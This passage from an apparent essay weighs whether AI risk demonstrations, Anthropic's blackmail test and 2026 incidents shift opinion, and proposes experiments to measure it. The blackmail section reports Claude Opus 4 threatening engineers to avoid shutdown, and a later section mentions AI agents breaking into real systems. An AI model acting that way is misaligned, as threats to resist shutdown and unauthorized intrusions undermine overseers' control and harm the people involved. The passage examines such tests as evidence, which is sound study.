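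Josh Lowenthal, a California assemblyman who let CivAI imitate his voice and appearance, called the presentation a wake-up call. Michael Moore, the chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, showed it to election officials and said more people were telling him they really understood. These are impressions from people who chose to take part, and Lowenthal was already on the assembly's privacy committee. Pluribus News reports no survey of what audiences believed before and after the presentation.

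The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for mandatory safety rules, held an exhibition in a congressional office building in February 2025. Researchers from 14 universities let a congressman and many congressional staff try systems that illustrated risks such as fake audio. The center's director said in its announcement, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress* (2025), that he was confident the exhibition would help motivate Congress to pass legislation. The announcement contains no measurements of opinion.

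An organizer could measure the effect of such sessions without turning anyone away. Moore took the CivAI demonstration to election officials in Arizona's 15 counties. He could have shown it to a randomly chosen group of counties first, then surveyed all the officials before showing it to the rest, who would have served as the control group. Fifteen counties are too few to detect a small change, but the same method would work for a larger programme.

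#### The blackmail exercise

In May 2025, Anthropic reported a test with a fictional scenario in which its Claude Opus 4 model often used blackmail to avoid being shut down. *Anthropic's new AI model threatened to reveal engineer's affair* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the model threatened to expose the secrets of the scenario's engineers, who were going to switch it off.

A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, which studies whether AI systems act as people intend, later told the New Yorker writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the exercise was "to have something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people" (quoted in Willison, 2026). The staff member hoped to make the risk salient to people who had never thought about it. Such people are more likely to be persuaded than the knowledgeable optimists in Byrnes's argument, who can say that they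 expected the result.

This was one employee's account, and colleagues may have had other reasons for the test. Whatever its purpose, the model did produce the threats, which shows that such behavior is possible. But when researchers build a scenario to produce a striking result, they choose the task, as the maker did in Gina's example, so the result is weak evidence of how often the model would behave this way in ordinary use.

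People can also remember a vivid result after the system has changed. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had written new training material in which fictional AI characters face similar situations, choose differently and explain why. If this training worked, a policymaker who remembers only the blackmail has an outdated picture of Anthropic's models. Neither the staff member's remark nor the news reports show whether the exercise changed any policymaker's beliefs, worry or support for a law.

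### ChatGPT and the incidents of 2026

Some events work as demonstrations even though nobody planned them to change opinion about AI risk. Researchers surveyed 524 local US officials in 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and 504 in 2023, after it. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) reports that the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56% to 74%. Support rose from 43% to 68% among Republicans and from 75% to 84% among Democrats.

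Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain an 18-point rise, but ChatGPT is not the only other possible cause. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders signed a public statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Officials may have responded to using ChatGPT, to such warnings or to the news coverage of both. In the UK experiment, people who used ChatGPT became less supportive of limits on AI. The two groups and questions differ, but this result is a reason to doubt that officials wanted regulation simply because they had tried ChatGPT.

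Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the United States and elsewhere rarely searched for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots. Searches measure attention, but someone who searches for the term may support regulation, oppose it or only be curious.

Unlike ChatGPT's release, the 2026 disclosures that AI agents had broken into real systems revealed harm as well as ability. Two polls taken months apart would again mix the effect of the disclosures with that of other news. A poll already under way when such a story broke would give better evidence, since researchers could compare people who answered in the days before and after. This comparison would still measure the effect of all the coverage, including any expert warnings, and not just the effect of learning what the agents had done.

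### An experiment that compares the two

Menon and Zhang randomized forecasts, and Haslberger and colleagues randomized the use of a chatbot, but their results are not comparable because the participants, outcomes and countries differed. *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?*, by Haslberger, Gingrich and Emmenegger, describes a planned experiment that would include both kinds of information. The researchers would show videos to 3,000 people in the United States and 3,000 in Germany. One video presents experts' predictions about AI and the economy, and the other simulates meeting AI as a co-worker or competitor. Each has a positive and a negative version, which the researchers would assign at random.

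The researchers expect the predictions to influence views on abstract policies that steer technology, and the personal encounter to have more effect on concrete ones, such as compensation for workers. The conference abstract gives no results. It mentions only policy preferences as outcomes, so the study may not show whether either video changes what people think AI can do or when they think it will be able to do more.

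An experiment could separate the effect of seeing something real from the effect of vividness by randomly assigning people to a vivid demonstration, a dull demonstration, a vivid projection, or a dull projection, all about the same subject, such as AI that writes software. A fifth group, the control, would watch or read something unrelated.

All five groups would then answer separate questions about the four outcomes. For capability, they would estimate how often a current system succeeds at particular tasks, including some that it fails. Researchers could compare these answers with actual results to see whether the vivid demonstration had made people's beliefs more accurate or just more optimistic. For timing, participants would give a year or answer "never". For policy, they would rate specific laws and could sign a real petition. Boffa, Levi and colleagues (2026) included signatures on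 Change.org in their survey experiment on AI and jobs with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy.

The experiment would need about 1,400 people in the first four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an overall difference of 0.15 standard deviations between demonstrations and projections. It would need about 5,600 to have the same chance of detecting a difference of that size in how much vividness adds to each. Researchers should also repeat the questions a few weeks later, because people alarmed by a striking film may return to their old opinions before they have a chance to act on the new ones.
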